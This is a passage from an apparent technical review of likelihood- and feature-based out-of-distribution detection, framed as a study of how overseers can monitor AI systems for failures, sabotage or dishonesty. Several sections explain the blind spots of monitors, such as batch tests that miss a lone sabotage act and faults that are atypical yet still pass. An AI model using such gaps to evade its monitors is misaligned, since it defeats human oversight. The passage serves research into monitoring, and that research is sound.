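Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, propose an explanation that handles the noise correctly. If images come from a source *Q* and a model *P_θ* scores them, the average cost is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = H(Q) + D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)$$

*H(Q)* is the entropy of the source, which is larger for more varied images. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the amount added by using the wrong model, and is never negative. A source can have a large KL divergence and still have a low sum if its images are simple enough.

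The 2018 results give a rough estimate of how much unfamiliarity lowers the likelihood. A Glow trained on house numbers scored 2.057 bits per dimension on new house numbers, and one trained on CIFAR-10 photographs scored 2.389 on them, so using the wrong model added 0.33 bits per dimension. Photographs scored 3.464 under the CIFAR-10 model, so the increase would have had to exceed 1.41 bits to make house numbers less likely than photographs. The likelihood includes a penalty for unfamiliarity, but the simplicity of house numbers outweighs it.

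The entropy account explains both the one-way pattern and the results for plain images, which have almost no entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also show that a reversal on average can hold for individual images. When familiar and unfamiliar images are paired at random, and the average gap in log-likelihood is four times the gap's standard deviation, the model rates the unfamiliar image as more likely in at least 15 of 16 pairs.

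An intervention also supports this account. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim (2026) perturbs each image before a flow model scores it, using stronger perturbations for images that are less similar to a stored bank of familiar ones. This raises the entropy of unfamiliar images, and the flow then rates them as less likely than familiar ones. The order stayed correct even when the flow received meaningless noise in place of the image. In that case, the information about what was familiar can only have come from the image bank, and the flow was responding to the entropy.

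Results for CelebA faces conflict. Zhang and colleagues scored them with a PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 and got 3.33 bits per dimension, against 3.12 for new CIFAR-10 images, so the faces were slightly less likely. Kamkari and colleagues found the opposite tendency, with AUROCs of 0.391 for a flow and 0.360 for a diffusion model, but they used a simplified, cropped version of the faces, which may account for the difference. The identity is consistent with either result because it has two unknown terms. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem didn't measure these terms, and note that entropy is hard to estimate in so many dimensions.

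### Neighbouring pixels

The entropy account doesn't explain why encoding house numbers takes so few extra bits. One would expect a model that had learned what animals and vehicles look like to do badly on digits.

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the reason in the layers of flows. A typical layer hides half of the pixels, often in a checkerboard pattern, and a small network predicts them from the visible ones. The layer subtracts the prediction and multiplies the remainder by a scale factor. When the prediction is good, the remainder is small, so the layer can use a large scale factor, which raises the volume term. An image therefore gets a high likelihood when its pixels are easy to predict from their neighbours, as they are in most images, especially those with large patches of one colour. The same reasoning probably applies to the constant-volume flow, where a good prediction leaves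 small remainders, which put the image near the centre of the Gaussian.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea more directly by building a PixelCNN that sees only nearby pixels, at most three rows or columns away. Its samples have consistent textures but show no recognisable objects. After training on CIFAR-10, it scored 2.13 bits per dimension on house numbers, the same as a full PixelCNN. On new CIFAR-10 images, it scored 3.25 and the full model 3.12. Learning larger structure therefore improved the full model's score on familiar images by only 0.13 bits per dimension, while its scores on the two sets of images differed by 0.99. I think this is the most informative experiment of the group, because it measures how little the likelihood depends on what the picture shows.

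Flows can tell the sets apart if they are trained to. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, the two separated cleanly. But CelebA faces, which weren't used in that training, kept a likelihood similar to CIFAR-10's. The researchers also added a narrow bottleneck to the predicting networks so that they couldn't just copy neighbouring pixels. This made digits less likely than clothing in a flow trained on clothing, but house numbers remained slightly more likely than faces in a flow trained on faces.

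### The choice of prior

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, suspect that the cause is the prior, the Gaussian at the other end of the transformation. Images of clothing form separate clusters, such as trousers and sneakers, while a standard Gaussian is a single cloud. A smooth, reversible transformation can't split one cloud into two, so some of the space between the clusters gets a high likelihood, and unfamiliar images may land there.

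Kamoi and Kobayashi trained Glow on trousers and sneakers only, once with a single Gaussian as the prior and once with two Gaussians set far apart. With two Gaussians, the average negative log-likelihood of handwritten digits rose from 1,372 to 2,680, so the digits became much less likely. On CIFAR-10, the change of prior had only a limited effect, even though they had reduced the training set to two clusters of similar images.

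One of their own results also counts against the mismatch as the main cause. A Glow with a single Gaussian, trained only on sneakers, had just one kind of clothing to fit, yet it gave digits a negative log-likelihood of 1,595, still far below 2,680. A PixelCNN shows the same reversal, even though it has no such prior.

### High density, little probability

None of this explains why the models don't generate house numbers. Typicality could, because a model's samples rarely come from its densest region. The likelihoods of house numbers would then be too high to be typical of a CIFAR-10 model. This fits the plain grey image too, but it doesn't explain why house numbers are in the dense region. It also helps little with faces, whose likelihoods are close to those of familiar images. Kirichenko and colleagues' CIFAR-10 Glow had an AUROC of only 0.529 on CelebA.

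Kamkari and colleagues give a geometric answer based on intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways an image can vary and still belong to its set. A digit on a plain background can vary in fewer ways than a photograph. Their example is a model in three dimensions that puts nearly all of its probability around a flat sheet and a tiny share around a distant thread. Suppose the sheet and the thread each have a spread of 1 in their long directions and one ten-millionth in their thin directions, and the thread holds a millionth of the probability. The density at the middle of the thread is then about ten times that at the middle of the sheet, because the thread is thin in two directions and the sheet in only one. Even so, only about one sample in a million would come from the thread.

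This also explains the direction of the effect. If the unfamiliar images had a higher dimension than the training images, a high density around them would add up to a lot of probability, and the model would generate them. Measurements agree with the theory on the main pairs. A flow trained on clothing gave digits a higher likelihood and a lower estimated dimension than clothing. Using both quantities to detect house numbers raised the AUROC under a CIFAR-10 flow from 0.063 to 0.936.

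### Which explanations are compatible?

Most of these explanations answer different parts of the question. Local correlations explain why a model trained on photographs predicts the pixels of house numbers so well. The low entropy of the house-number images explains why good predictions give them a higher likelihood than the photographs. The variance account is a rough version of the same point, since shrinking the spread of a set lowers its entropy. The low dimension of the house-number images explains how the model can give them a high density and still never produce them. Kamkari and colleagues describe their account as complementary to that of Kirichenko and colleagues.

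The main disagreement is about whether a perfect model would make the same mistake. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue that it could, because the identity holds for any model. They concede that if house numbers could never occur among CIFAR-10 photographs, a perfect model would give them a density of zero and catch them all, and they accept that poor fit may be part of the problem. Kamkari and colleagues think it very plausible that the two sets of images don't overlap. In their view, a model can be good nearly everywhere and wrong only in a region of tiny volume, which would hardly affect its samples or its score on familiar images.

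That seems the better reading of this experiment, since CIFAR-10 doesn't contain close-ups of house numbers. The entropy argument applies fully where the sources do overlap. Even unlimited training data wouldn't help there, though a different score might.

### From pixels to activations

All of these densities are over pixels, and part of the problem is specific to them. Unlike pixels, activations don't form a grid in which neighbouring entries are nearly the same. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on two sets of physics measurements, with 15 and 50 values per example, and the flows rated the unfamiliar class as less likely on average, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.88. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines why the reversal is rare in such data.

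Using learned features instead of pixels also helps models detect unfamiliar images. Kirichenko and colleagues passed the images through EfficientNet, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and fitted flows to the 1,792 numbers it computed for each one. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.06 to 0.73, and for flows trained on faces or house numbers it was above 0.99. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) also attribute the failure to properties of image space in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. They report that, with a good enough diffusion model, likelihoods over a pre-trained network's features detect unfamiliar images about as well as the best other methods.

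These features come from networks trained to recognise objects, and the test was to detect different objects. Using an activation monitor to tell a model's honest answers from its dishonest ones is harder if both concern the same topic in the same words.

The entropy identity, however, applies to activations as well as pixels. The damped network in the Gaussian example is one case. A model trapped in a repetitive loop could be another if the loop lowers the entropy of its states by more than the size of the mismatch term, even when those states lie in a region that normal operation never reaches.

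## Can a better score repair likelihood-based detection?

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed the typicality test in 2019. It flags unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones, which makes it an obvious repair for a flow that assigns too high a likelihood to images of house numbers. Researchers have since proposed many other scores, and several work on the pairs of image sets that exposed the problem. Whether a score also works on other pairs depends on the assumptions about anomalies built into it.

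### The typicality test

The test judges a batch of *M* images at once. Before deployment, the overseer runs the trained model on its own training images and averages their negative log-likelihoods, which gives an estimate *Ĥ* of the model's entropy. The overseer then takes a validation set (images from the same source that the model didn't train on) and draws 50 artificial batches from it at random, allowing repeats. This resampling is called a bootstrap. Each batch gets the score

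$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m)\;-\;\hat H\;\right|$$

and the 99th percentile of the 50 scores becomes the threshold. In deployment, a new batch of *M* images raises an alarm if its score exceeds the threshold, which should happen for about 1 per cent of familiar batches.

One could also estimate the entropy from images the model generates, which would be closer to the definition of a typical set. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this and found that it usually worked no better than estimating from training images. For a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, the test using generated images flagged none of the 25-image batches from NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, while the test using training images flagged them all. In practice, the test therefore compares new images with the training data rather than with the model's own samples.

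The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged. It also flagged between 0 and 5 per cent of familiar ones.

| Model and training set | Unfamiliar set | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |
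| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When given ten images at a time, the test fixes the best-known failure, in which a model trained on photographs scores house numbers. The last two rows compare different models on the same pair of image sets, and they show that success also depends on which model computes the likelihood. The PixelCNN gave letters and clothing almost the same distribution of likelihoods. A test that needs more computation and also uses the images flagged every ten-image batch of letters, so this is a case of score overlap.

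Two other failures involve Glow. When trained on CelebA faces, it gave CIFAR-10 photographs an average likelihood closer to the training average than it gave new faces, so no threshold could flag the photographs and pass the faces. When trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20 per cent of batches from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, even with 150 images per batch. If batch averages are roughly normally distributed, this implies the two sets' average likelihoods differ by only about a seventh of the spread among single images. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100. That seems wrong, because the two sets share no classes and the researchers' own theory predicts trouble when the unfamiliar set lies inside the familiar one, not the other way round.

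### Why batches help

Averaging over a batch reduces chance variation. Suppose that negative log-likelihoods have a mean of 100 for familiar images and 85 for unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 10 for both. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the test catches 14 per cent of unfamiliar images when they are tested one at a time, 32 per cent of pairs and 98 per cent of batches of ten.

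But all ten images have to come from the unfamiliar source. If one is unfamiliar and nine are familiar, the batch average moves by only 1.5, and the test flags about 2 per cent of these batches. That is barely above the false-positive rate and much worse than testing each image separately. An overseer who wants to catch an AI system's first act of sabotage faces the same problem, because the system's states before and after the act may be normal.

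Wang and colleagues tested single images with a two-sided test, which flags an image if its likelihood is far from the median for familiar images in either direction. With deep autoregressive models (the family that includes PixelCNN), the test's AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.93 over six pairs of image sets. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.16 with the usual one-sided test to 0.69 with the two-sided test. On CelebA faces it fell from 0.88 to 0.77, because the two-sided test doesn't use the fact that faces are less likely.

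### What the test can't detect

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that their test works given enough data, but their proof excludes the case already mentioned, in which a source's typical set lies inside the model's. By the entropy identity, the test misses a source if its images are simpler than the model's by exactly enough to offset the mismatch between the source and the model.

For example, suppose the model is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a fault produces normally distributed values with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6. The fault's average squared value is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, the same as in normal operation. The log-likelihood depends only on the squared value, so its average is also the same. The fault's distribution has 0.51 nats less entropy than the model's and a KL divergence of 0.51 nats from it. No batch is large enough for the typicality test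 to detect this fault reliably, although an overseer who averaged the values would notice it within a few dozen samples.

Errors in the model enlarge this blind spot. In *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, Laine and Tomlin (2020) generated data from 20 well-separated Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions and trained five models with exactly the right form to represent it. Each model used only about 12 of its 20 clusters and filled some of the gaps between the true clusters. Nearly all the real data fell in each model's typical set, so checking the models on familiar data would not have revealed these errors. But only about 40 per cent of each model's samples were typical of the true distribution, and the typicality test would accept the rest as normal.

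Laine and Tomlin propose training several models and flagging anything that is atypical for at least one of them. This relies on the models making different mistakes. Their five models did, since most samples from one were atypical for the others, but the method would still miss a fault in a region that contains no normal data but that all five treat as typical.

### Using more than one number

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* points out that most repairs, including typicality, still reduce an image to one or a few numbers derived from the likelihood. Some methods keep more information. Density of states estimation, for example, computes a flow's total log-likelihood, its Gaussian term and its volume term, and learns which combinations of the three are normal. It could therefore detect a low Gaussian term and a high volume term that cancel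 in the total. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a benchmark for recordings of the brain's electrical activity, tests this method alongside typicality.

Wang and colleagues look for patterns in a model's prediction errors. The model predicts each colour value in an image from the values before it. Its errors should be uncorrelated, like white noise, on familiar images, but may be correlated on unfamiliar ones. The test adds up the squared correlations between errors at fixed vertical distances from each other, a choice that relies on knowing that the data are images. Its AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.97 on the same six pairs.

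The test did about as well when a simple linear formula replaced the deep model, with AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.99. Wang and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks don't necessarily measure whether a model understands what a picture shows. A good score on them is therefore weak evidence that a method would catch a failure that differs only in meaning. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) uses a related method that turns each image back into noise with a flow, then statistically tests how well that noise fits a normal distribution.

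### Comparing two densities

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that the density of familiar data was never the right quantity. It can tell an overseer whether a point is an outlier, but the overseer wants to know whether the point came from somewhere else, and that depends on the other source too. If a share α of cases are failures, Bayes' rule gives

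$$P(\text{failure}\mid x) = \frac{\alpha\, r(x)}{\alpha\, r(x) + 1-\alpha}, \qquad r(x)=\frac{p_{\text{failure}}(x)}{p_{\text{normal}}(x)}$$

and the likelihood ratio *r* is the only part that depends on *x*. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, no other test catches more failures at the same false-positive rate than one that flags high values of *r*.

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with normal cases centred on 0 and failures centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The points 2 and −2 have the same density in normal operation, about 0.054, but the ratio of failure density to normal density is 7.4 at 2 and 0.0025 at −2. If 1 per cent of cases are failures, the chance that a case is a failure is about 7 per cent at 2 and 0.0025 per cent at −2. A detector that uses only the normal density has to give both points the same score.

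A worse model of normal operation can give a better detector. In this example, the correct density gives an AUROC of 0.86. Li and colleagues note that moving the model's centre far to the left makes detection as good as it can be, because the detector then flags only large values. The AUROC rises to 0.92, although the model now describes normal operation badly. However, choosing this shift requires knowing that failures lie on the right.

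Overseers seldom know the density of failures, so they need a substitute for it. Zhang and Wischik credit Bishop with observing that flagging low-density inputs is itself a likelihood-ratio test that assumes anomalies are spread evenly over all possible inputs. Almost all possible images are random noise, the one kind of unfamiliar image that Glow correctly rated as less likely than photographs.

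Other scores replace this assumption with a more specific one:

- *Background ratios* come from Ren and colleagues, who trained a second model on altered copies of the familiar images. The alterations are meant to destroy the objects but preserve the background. Dividing one likelihood by the other should cancel the background and leave a score for the objects. This assumes that the anomalies have ordinary backgrounds, and that one can separate background from content.
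- *Complexity corrections* come from Serrà and colleagues, who added the length of the compressed image file to the log-likelihood, both in bits. Suppose a general-purpose compressor needs 18,000 bits for a photograph and 10,000 for a house number. Glow needs about 10,600 and 7,300, so it saves 7,400 bits on the photograph and only 2,700 on the house number. The house number now looks less normal. This assumes that the model has no special advantage on anomalies.
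- *Local-feature ratios* divide the likelihood under a full model by the likelihood under one that sees only nearby pixels. With the PixelCNNs trained on CIFAR-10, the full model had an advantage on new photographs but none on house numbers. This assumes that anomalies share the small-scale texture of familiar images but lack their larger structure.

An overseer can also train the second model on a large collection of real images from elsewhere. Zhang and Wischik report that this works better than altering familiar images, and they suspect that this is because the collection resembles the anomalies in the tests. They write that it is an open question how well any such substitute extends to other anomalies.

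### Likelihood and dimension together

Kamkari and colleagues' detector does not use a second density. It flags an image if the likelihood is low, or if the likelihood is high but the image's local intrinsic dimension is low. The second rule is meant to catch images in thin regions of high density that a model never samples from.

The method estimates the dimension by varying the list of numbers from which a flow builds the image and counting how many independent directions change the image appreciably. The cut-off for "appreciably" is chosen so that the estimates on training images match those of a standard nearest-neighbour method. Choosing it this way requires no examples of anomalies.

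They compared the methods using the same flow for each training set, with these AUROCs:

| Training set | Unfamiliar set | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Background ratio | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.939 | 0.666 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.299 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.479 | 0.396 | 0.655 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.302 | 0.987 |
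| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.639 | 0.099 | 0.996 |

The complexity correction improves detection in the first three rows but worsens it in the last two, where plain likelihood already worked. It raises the scores of complex images, which is the wrong adjustment when the unfamiliar images are the more complex ones. Kamkari and colleagues say that researchers often omitted these "easy" pairs from their comparisons, and that the corrections seem to overfit to the hard ones.

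The dual threshold looks best throughout, but its results are somewhat inflated because its curve uses the best pair of thresholds at each false-positive rate, which only someone with labelled anomalies could choose. Choosing the best pair also means that the method can't do worse than plain likelihood, since the dimension threshold can always be switched off. The method assumes that familiar and unfamiliar images don't overlap, and that any anomalies with a high likelihood are simpler than the familiar images. Faces under a CIFAR-10 model probably fit the second assumption badly, which would explain the 0.655.

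### Density depends on the coordinates

Even a perfect model of normal operation wouldn't guarantee that a detector catches anomalies. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) argues that if two recordings can be converted into each other without losing information, a detector with unlimited data should flag the same events in both. Detectors based on density can flag different events.

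Suppose a sensor gives readings *x* between 0 and 1 with density 2*x*, so that small readings are rare. One engineer records *x* itself, another records *x*² and a third records *x*⁴. Any of them could recover the others' numbers exactly. As with flows, converting the density means correcting for the stretching, here by dividing by the slope of the new scale. The slope of *x*⁴ is 4*x*³, so the third engineer's density is 2*x*/4*x*³ = 1/(2*x*²). If each engineer flags the 5 per cent of readings with the lowest density, they get these results:

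| Recorded quantity | Density where *x* = 0.1 | Density where *x* = 0.9 | Readings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0.2 | 1.8 | *x* below 0.22 |
| *x*² | 1 | 1 | no basis for choosing |
| *x*⁴ | 50 | 0.62 | *x* above 0.97 |

All three engineers know the true density, yet the first and the third flag opposite ends of the scale. The typicality test doesn't help the second engineer, because every reading has exactly the average log-density and the test never raises an alarm.

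Le Lan and Dinh prove that for nearly any ranking of the points, a reversible change of coordinates can make the density follow it, and the change needs to alter only one coordinate. Fixing the overall distribution in advance doesn't prevent this kind of reordering, because in two or more dimensions, twisting a small region can swap a normal point with an anomalous one without changing that distribution. So even a flow that turns normal data into a perfect standard Gaussian isn't guaranteed to put anomalies in its tails.

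One of their examples needs no deliberate distortion. They generate an image in which almost all pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels. But the black pixels are spread over a thousand times as many colours as the white ones, so black and white pixels have the same density, and a density detector flags only the grey ones.

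Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that few engineers choose coordinates to defeat a detector. Linear changes of coordinates are also harmless, since they multiply every density by the same constant. But neural network layers aren't linear, and nobody designed their coordinates to give dangerous states a low density. When a density detector works on activations, it works because training happened to give those states a low density. That may well be common, but an overseer has to check that it happened.

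Likelihood ratios don't have this problem, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same slope, which cancels. But as already described, they require an explicit guess about how the anomalies are distributed.

### No detector works for every anomaly

Any fixed detector leaves some states unflagged, so it will never catch a fault that always produces the same one of those states. Yet if normal states vary continuously, the total variation distance between the distributions of normal and faulty states is 1, so someone who had seen the fault once could write a rule that catches it every time.

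Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove more generally that no method can guarantee better performance than chance without assumptions about which other sources matter. Unlike Le Lan and Dinh, they attribute the failures on images to errors in the models, and they assume that familiar and unfamiliar images don't overlap. Le Lan and Dinh reply that the slightest random noise in the images would make the two sets overlap, so one shouldn't assume they are separate.

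Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask whether more data could help. In their setting, a learner sees only normal examples and must choose a detector from a fixed class. Detection is learnable if the learner's error approaches that of the best detector in the class as examples accumulate, for every combination of normal cases and failures in a stated set of possibilities.

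If normal states and failures may overlap, no score learned from normal examples alone can repair likelihood-based detection in general. Suppose that 10 per cent of normal states fall in some region. If half of all failures fall there too, the region may be worth flagging, and if none do, it isn't. The normal examples are the same in both cases, so the learner can't determine from them whether to flag the region, however many it has.

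Detection may not be learnable even when normal and abnormal data don't overlap. Fang and colleagues show that, without overlap, detectors built from standard fully connected neural networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends the negative result to detectors of any form, and to learners that can use any number of examples before stopping. After any finite number of normal examples, the space between them could still belong to either normal operation or failures.

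They also prove a no-free-lunch theorem for cases where the overseer's assumptions restrict where normal cases and failures can occur, but not how often they occur at each place. The theorem also requires that there are arbitrarily large collections of points that could be divided between normal cases and failures in every possible way (an infinite VC dimension). Under these conditions, no fixed number of examples guarantees a given accuracy. A state that hasn't yet appeared might be a failure or a rare normal state.

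### Anomalies that a detector can learn

These theorems don't rule out detectors that target a restricted class of anomalies. Garov and Chaudhuri describe a general strategy of accepting a state only if no failure consistent with the assumptions could have produced it. If the overseer knows that every failure lies more than a distance τ from every normal state, the detector can accept anything within τ of a reference example and flag the rest. It then misses no failures, and its false alarms become rarer as the reference set grows. If normal states also fit inside a region of known size, the overseer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

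Detection is also learnable without a minimum distance between normal cases and failures if the two don't overlap and the density of either one varies smoothly, within a known limit. It is learnable, too, if normal states have a density and fill a convex region (one without holes or dents), though then no fixed number of examples is enough for every such region. Fang and colleagues say their theory also supports detection when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, but they conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

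The distance assumption is hard to meet in high dimensions. In the Gaussian example with 4,096 entries, two normal states typically lie about 90 apart, and even with 200,000 reference examples, the nearest one to a new normal state is roughly 87 away. To avoid constant false alarms, the overseer would have to set τ at around 87 or more. The guarantee would then cover only failures further than that from every normal state, which excludes the three-standard-deviation fault because it moves a state by only 3.

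Real data are less spread out than this Gaussian, so useful values of τ may be much smaller. Garov and Chaudhuri think detectors may do well on benchmarks because benchmark data have favourable properties of this kind. They say such separation often appears when unfamiliar data differ in meaning or style, or in the features of a suitably trained network.

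## Do unfamiliar or harmful inputs land far from normal ones in learned features?

The separation that Garov and Chaudhuri describe may appear in a trained network's features, the activations it computes in its later layers. But training rewards only features that help with the network's task, and a difference an overseer cares about may be irrelevant to that task.

### Dogs that resemble cats

Li and colleagues trained a small image classifier on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) until it labelled 95 per cent of new images correctly, then tested it on images of dogs. Fur or ears, for example, are enough to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, and dogs have those too. Training didn't require the network to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so its features for dogs landed among its features for cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537,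 barely better than guessing.

The pixels of the house-number images contained the difference, but the likelihood score did not reflect it properly. With dogs and cats, the network may have discarded the difference before the detector received anything. The only evidence for this is one detector's AUROC and a plot of the two main directions of variation, so dogs might still differ from cats in some other direction.

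Some of this loss is deliberate. Hospitals use different scanners, and engineers want a classifier to give the same diagnosis whichever scanner took the image. They therefore design and train networks to ignore differences between scanners, which also makes those differences harder to detect in the network's features.

### Splitting the error

Li and colleagues estimated how much information a network discards by training a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. No real anomaly detector has such labels, so the oracle's AUROC estimates the best that any detector could do with those features.

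They also gave the Mahalanobis detector some help that it wouldn't normally get. They found the main directions in which the familiar and unfamiliar features vary, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever number gave the best AUROC. With *A* for AUROC, the detector's total error then splits into three parts:

$$1-A_{\text{distance}} = \underbrace{(1-A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{selected}}-A_{\text{distance}})}_{\text{irrelevant}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{selected}})}_{\text{other}}$$

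Suppose the ordinary distance has an AUROC of 0.75, the distance in selected directions 0.87 and the oracle 0.92. Indistinguishable features then account for 0.08 of the total error of 0.25, irrelevant features for 0.12 and other causes for 0.05. Indistinguishable features are a form of state overlap. Irrelevant features cause score overlap, because the distance adds up many directions that carry no information about the failure, like the 4,095 uninformative entries in the Gaussian example.

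The experiment tested four ImageNet-trained networks on three sets of unfamiliar images: objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes (ImageNet-OOD), close-ups of textures, and plants and animals from iNaturalist. Selecting the directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, which have the same basic design as language models, this selection closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

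An overseer can't make that selection in advance. In one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at recognising textures and iNaturalist photographs. The best choice of distance is also uncertain. Li and colleagues took features from a ResNet-50, an older type of network, and gradually replaced the measured covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike. The resulting model fit familiar images less and less well, but its detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. This is the opposite of the early finding that Mahalanobis distance works better than Euclidean distance.

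Adding examples of unfamiliar things to the training data helps a network recognize other unfamiliar things only if they are similar to those examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for "anything else" that contained cups and skyscrapers. It put bottles and cans in the third class, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

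The problem shrinks slowly as networks get larger and learn richer features. In the largest model tested, a vision transformer pre-trained on images from across the internet, the oracle still had an error of over 5 per cent on ImageNet-OOD. That is an AUROC of nearly 0.95, which by the bound given earlier requires a total variation distance of at least about two thirds, so the features still contain plenty of usable information. The best of six standard anomaly scores nonetheless did worse than the oracle at every model size, so much of the remaining error came from the scores.

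### Confident labels for unfamiliar images

Many detectors use the classifier's confidence instead of its features. A classifier's last layer converts its features into one number per class, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. If no class gets a high probability, the detector flags the input.

Li and colleagues tested four scores of this type on 14 networks, setting each threshold so that 5 per cent of familiar images were flagged. On average, each score missed more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images. The scores did better on the largest network but still missed 45 to 56 per cent of the images in ImageNet-OOD.

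Logits measure how strongly the network favors one known class over the others, but not whether any of them applies. A network trained only on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with the same confidence it had for real trucks. Confidence also barely distinguished close-ups of stripes from ordinary ImageNet photographs. Familiar images can also get low confidence. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so no single class stands out. Confidence separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

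Li and colleagues found a similar result with BART, a language model that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another with 96 per cent accuracy. When they gave it sentence pairs from image captions, a source it hadn't trained on, the confidence scores failed to flag about 95 per cent of them. But the task was the same, and BART may have judged many of those pairs correctly, in which case an overseer looking for failures wouldn't have wanted them flagged. Benchmarks of this kind count every unfamiliar input as something to catch, even if the model can handle it.

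### Unsafe text as an outlier

Several detectors for language models have produced much better results. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning what safe prompts look like and flagging whatever departs from them. Its detector uses separate, fairly small embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector never reads the activations of the assistant it protects.

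In one of the embeddings tested, which had 1,024 dimensions, 10,000 safe instructions lay in a thin shell around their mean, closely matching what a Gaussian predicts. Toxic texts mostly lay outside the region that held 95 per cent of the safe ones, as anomaly detection assumes. The Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for the Euclidean distance.

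The full method uses neighbours instead of a single centre. Around each safe reference prompt, it draws a ball that just reaches that prompt's *k*-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. For a new prompt, it records whether any of these balls contain it, and how many do. It then draws a ball around the new prompt that just reaches its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts being tested, and records whether any reference prompts fall inside, and what share of them do. Repeating these four measurements with three embedding models gives twelve numbers per prompt. A standard one-class method, fitted only to the numbers from safe prompts, identifies unusual combinations.

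The detector used about 40,000 safe prompts as its reference and had seen no harmful examples. It reached an AUROC of 0.994 on OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts. When set to catch 95 per cent of these posts, it also flagged 2.0 per cent of safe prompts. Google's Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, flagged 52 per cent of safe prompts at the same detection rate. On another set of hateful and offensive posts, the figures were 3.5 per cent for the detector and 11 per cent for Perspective.

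The method succeeds partly because many harmful texts are tested together. If those texts resemble one another, the balls around them are small and contain few safe prompts, so the texts look unusual. When Ganguly and colleagues removed the two measurements that use other test prompts, the share of safe prompts flagged rose from about 1 or 2 per cent to between 20 and 35 per cent. A single harmful prompt among ordinary traffic would have no similar texts around it, so its detection rate could be closer to that of the reduced version.

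### An angle inside the model

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, by the independent researcher Llorente-Saguer (2026), presents LatentBiopsy, a detector that reads the monitored model's own activations at the last token of the prompt. It needs only 200 safe instructions as a reference set.

The method first finds the direction in which the 200 activations vary most. For each activation *x*, it computes the angle to that direction, **c**:

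$$\theta(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{x\cdot \mathbf{c}}{\lVert x\rVert}\right)$$

It then fits a normal distribution to the 200 angles and scores a new prompt by how far its angle is from their mean, in either direction. Dividing by the length of *x* removes the effect of the activation's size, which grows from layer to layer for reasons unrelated to meaning.

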